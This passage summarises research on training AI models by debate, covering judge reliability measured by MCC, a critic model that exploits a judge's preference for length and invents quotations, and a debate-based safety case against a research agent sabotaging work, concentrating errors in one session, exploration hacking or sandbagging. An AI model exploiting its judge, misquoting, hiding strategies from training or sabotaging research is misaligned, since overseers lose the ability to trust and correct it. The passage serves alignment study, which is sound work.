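Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when most solutions are correct. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 75 per cent of the time without distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when the judge is always right, about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are correct, and −1 when the judge is always wrong.

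Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. Let TN be the number of wrong solutions it rejects and FP the number it accepts. Then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Some invented figures show how the measure behaves when 75 solutions are correct and 25 are wrong.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
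|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet fooled | 70 | 10 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Fooled by Alice | 74 | 22 | 77% | 0.24 |
| Fooled by Bob | 25 | 1 | 49% | 0.29 |

When Alice fools the judge, accuracy drops by only eight points, but the coefficient falls by more than half. The coefficient also falls when Bob persuades the judge to reject good solutions. In the experiment, it declined steadily without a critic but held up much longer with one.

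A second reply from Alice helped only when the judge was very weak. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Adding a critique made this judge's verdicts more reliable, and adding Alice's rebuttal improved them again. With the rebuttal, Alice's accuracy was nearly as high as it had been under the normal judge with a critique alone. In the debates, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice answered in capital letters and accused him of misconduct.

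### The critic's advantage

These results depend on limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report in their summary of the work that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They think debate training will probably produce a critic who exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players.

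The 150-word limit may stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. The limit worked because the researchers had identified the weakness, which they could do because they knew the correct answers and could see accuracy collapse. On a question of policy or research strategy, they might see only that the critic wins often, which could equally mean that the solutions are bad.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of another 2026 experiment on mathematics problems. Debate training made the solutions more accurate there too, but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections and the verdicts became less reliable. Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse because training compares Alice's attempts with one another. If Bob's attacks cut a correct solution from seven votes to two, and a wrong one from three to one, the judge rejects both, but training still favours the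 correct one. It can no longer do so once Bob's attacks leave the two with the same number of votes.

The other experiment used a less capable system, Qwen3-30B, on easier problems, most of which it could already solve and its judge could already mark. The experimenters also limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 600 words, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. Their own system had harder problems and more to learn. With so many differences, the comparison can't show why one judge held up and the other didn't, but the collapse without word limits suggests that the limit was a large part of the reason.

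Arcadia Alignment, which imitated training by selecting the best of many samples, found that a more damaging critic added almost nothing to an ordinary one. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, critics that didn't learn alongside Alice did no better than having no critic. The results may differ because selection works on each problem separately, so it can't teach a system a trick that works on every problem, a limitation Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to please the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to get the right answer. A system can add a comment claiming that the judge is already convinced to any solution, while a method for one geometry problem may be useless for the next.

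### Which debater has to be honest

Bob was not honest in these debates, and he gained nothing by agreeing with a correct solution. In most runs he had instructions to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded and behaved just as he did under instructions to attack. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

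Kenton and colleagues accept this. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer, and they compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, Bob may lie as long as his attacks improve Alice's answers.

This gives up part of the original hope that both debaters would tell the truth at every equilibrium. Bob does better to make a false objection if it has any chance of winning votes. Alice can still learn to give correct answers, but they have to survive unfair criticism, and some correct answers may not be easy to defend against it.

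Bob's difficulty in persuading the judge of the truth is more troubling for the central claim. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the correct answers to train Bob. When they rewarded him for saying whether a solution was right, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. A debater can therefore learn to recognise mistakes long before it can get this judge to see them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too erratic for Bob to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

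The researchers checked only Alice's final answers, which she could get right by bad reasoning, so the evidence concerns her accuracy rather than her honesty. In another test they told her to give wrong answers, and training soon taught her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They call this a mild test, because a system with dishonest habits from earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt. Mathematics is also a favourable subject, because a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one where no answer is plainly correct.

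### What an honest equilibrium would support

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what developers could claim if training did produce a system that answers honestly at equilibrium. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Here the system is an agent that does AI research inside a company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The argument has four steps.

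1. Training has brought the system close to the equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Close to that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the company uses the system.
4. In this setting, so few errors can't cause a disaster.

The conclusion is a limit on how often the system goes wrong, and it does not establish that the system has good motives. Such a limit is enough only where serious harm would take many bad actions. The agent therefore works in an offline data centre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends out a research paper. Other debates then check the paper, and the company resets the data centre.

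A low average error rate does not rule out sabotage, because a scheming agent could concentrate its errors in one session. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions in a session, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per session with an average error rate of 1 per cent. That is an average of ten bad actions per session, but it is also 1,000 over 100 sessions, and the agent could save them all for a single session. Continued training is supposed to prevent this, but it can correct only the errors that debate detects.

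Besides a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, the steps rest on four assumptions.

| Assumption | How the argument fails without it |
|---|---|
| Good human input: people, or models that imitate them, usually judge the final claims correctly | The equilibrium rewards whatever exploits their systematic errors |
| Training reaches the equilibrium | The system settles into some other strategy, which may be dishonest |
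| Enough exploration: the system tries the strategies that would earn high rewards | It avoids certain arguments, so training never reinforces them |
| Honesty carries over to deployment | The system answers honestly in training and differently afterwards |

Debate needs good human input, and experiments on biased judges give reasons for concern about this. The training runs also show that an AI judge's preference for length can be enough to ruin a debate. They aren't direct evidence about human judges, since no person judged them.

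The assumption that training reaches the equilibrium has received the most attention. Win rates in the DeepMind experiment stabilised, which could mean either that the players were near an equilibrium or that both had got stuck. The safety case sketch lists this as an open problem. It adds that a system may know things through rules of thumb that it could defend only with an enormous argument, which would make an honest strategy very slow to learn. Guan and Hou failed to reach the honest equilibrium of prover-estimator debate, but their model had only about a billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about larger models.

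Very little is known about exploration in debate training. A system could keep a strategy out of its training by deliberately never trying it, which researchers call exploration hacking. One proposed check is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob. If Bob soon finds arguments that lower Alice's reward, the earlier training had missed them, perhaps because of exploration hacking. Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained models that had learned to underperform on purpose, and found that their performance recovered more slowly with weaker judges and longer debates.

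As for deployment, Kenton and colleagues tested Alice only on new problems of the same kind as those in training. The safety case sketch would have the company keep holding debates about the agent's actions and retraining it for as long as it is in use, rather than rely on honesty lasting by itself. This takes far more resources than discarding Bob when training ends. Even with this precaution, the sketch describes its argument as "not strong with current techniques".
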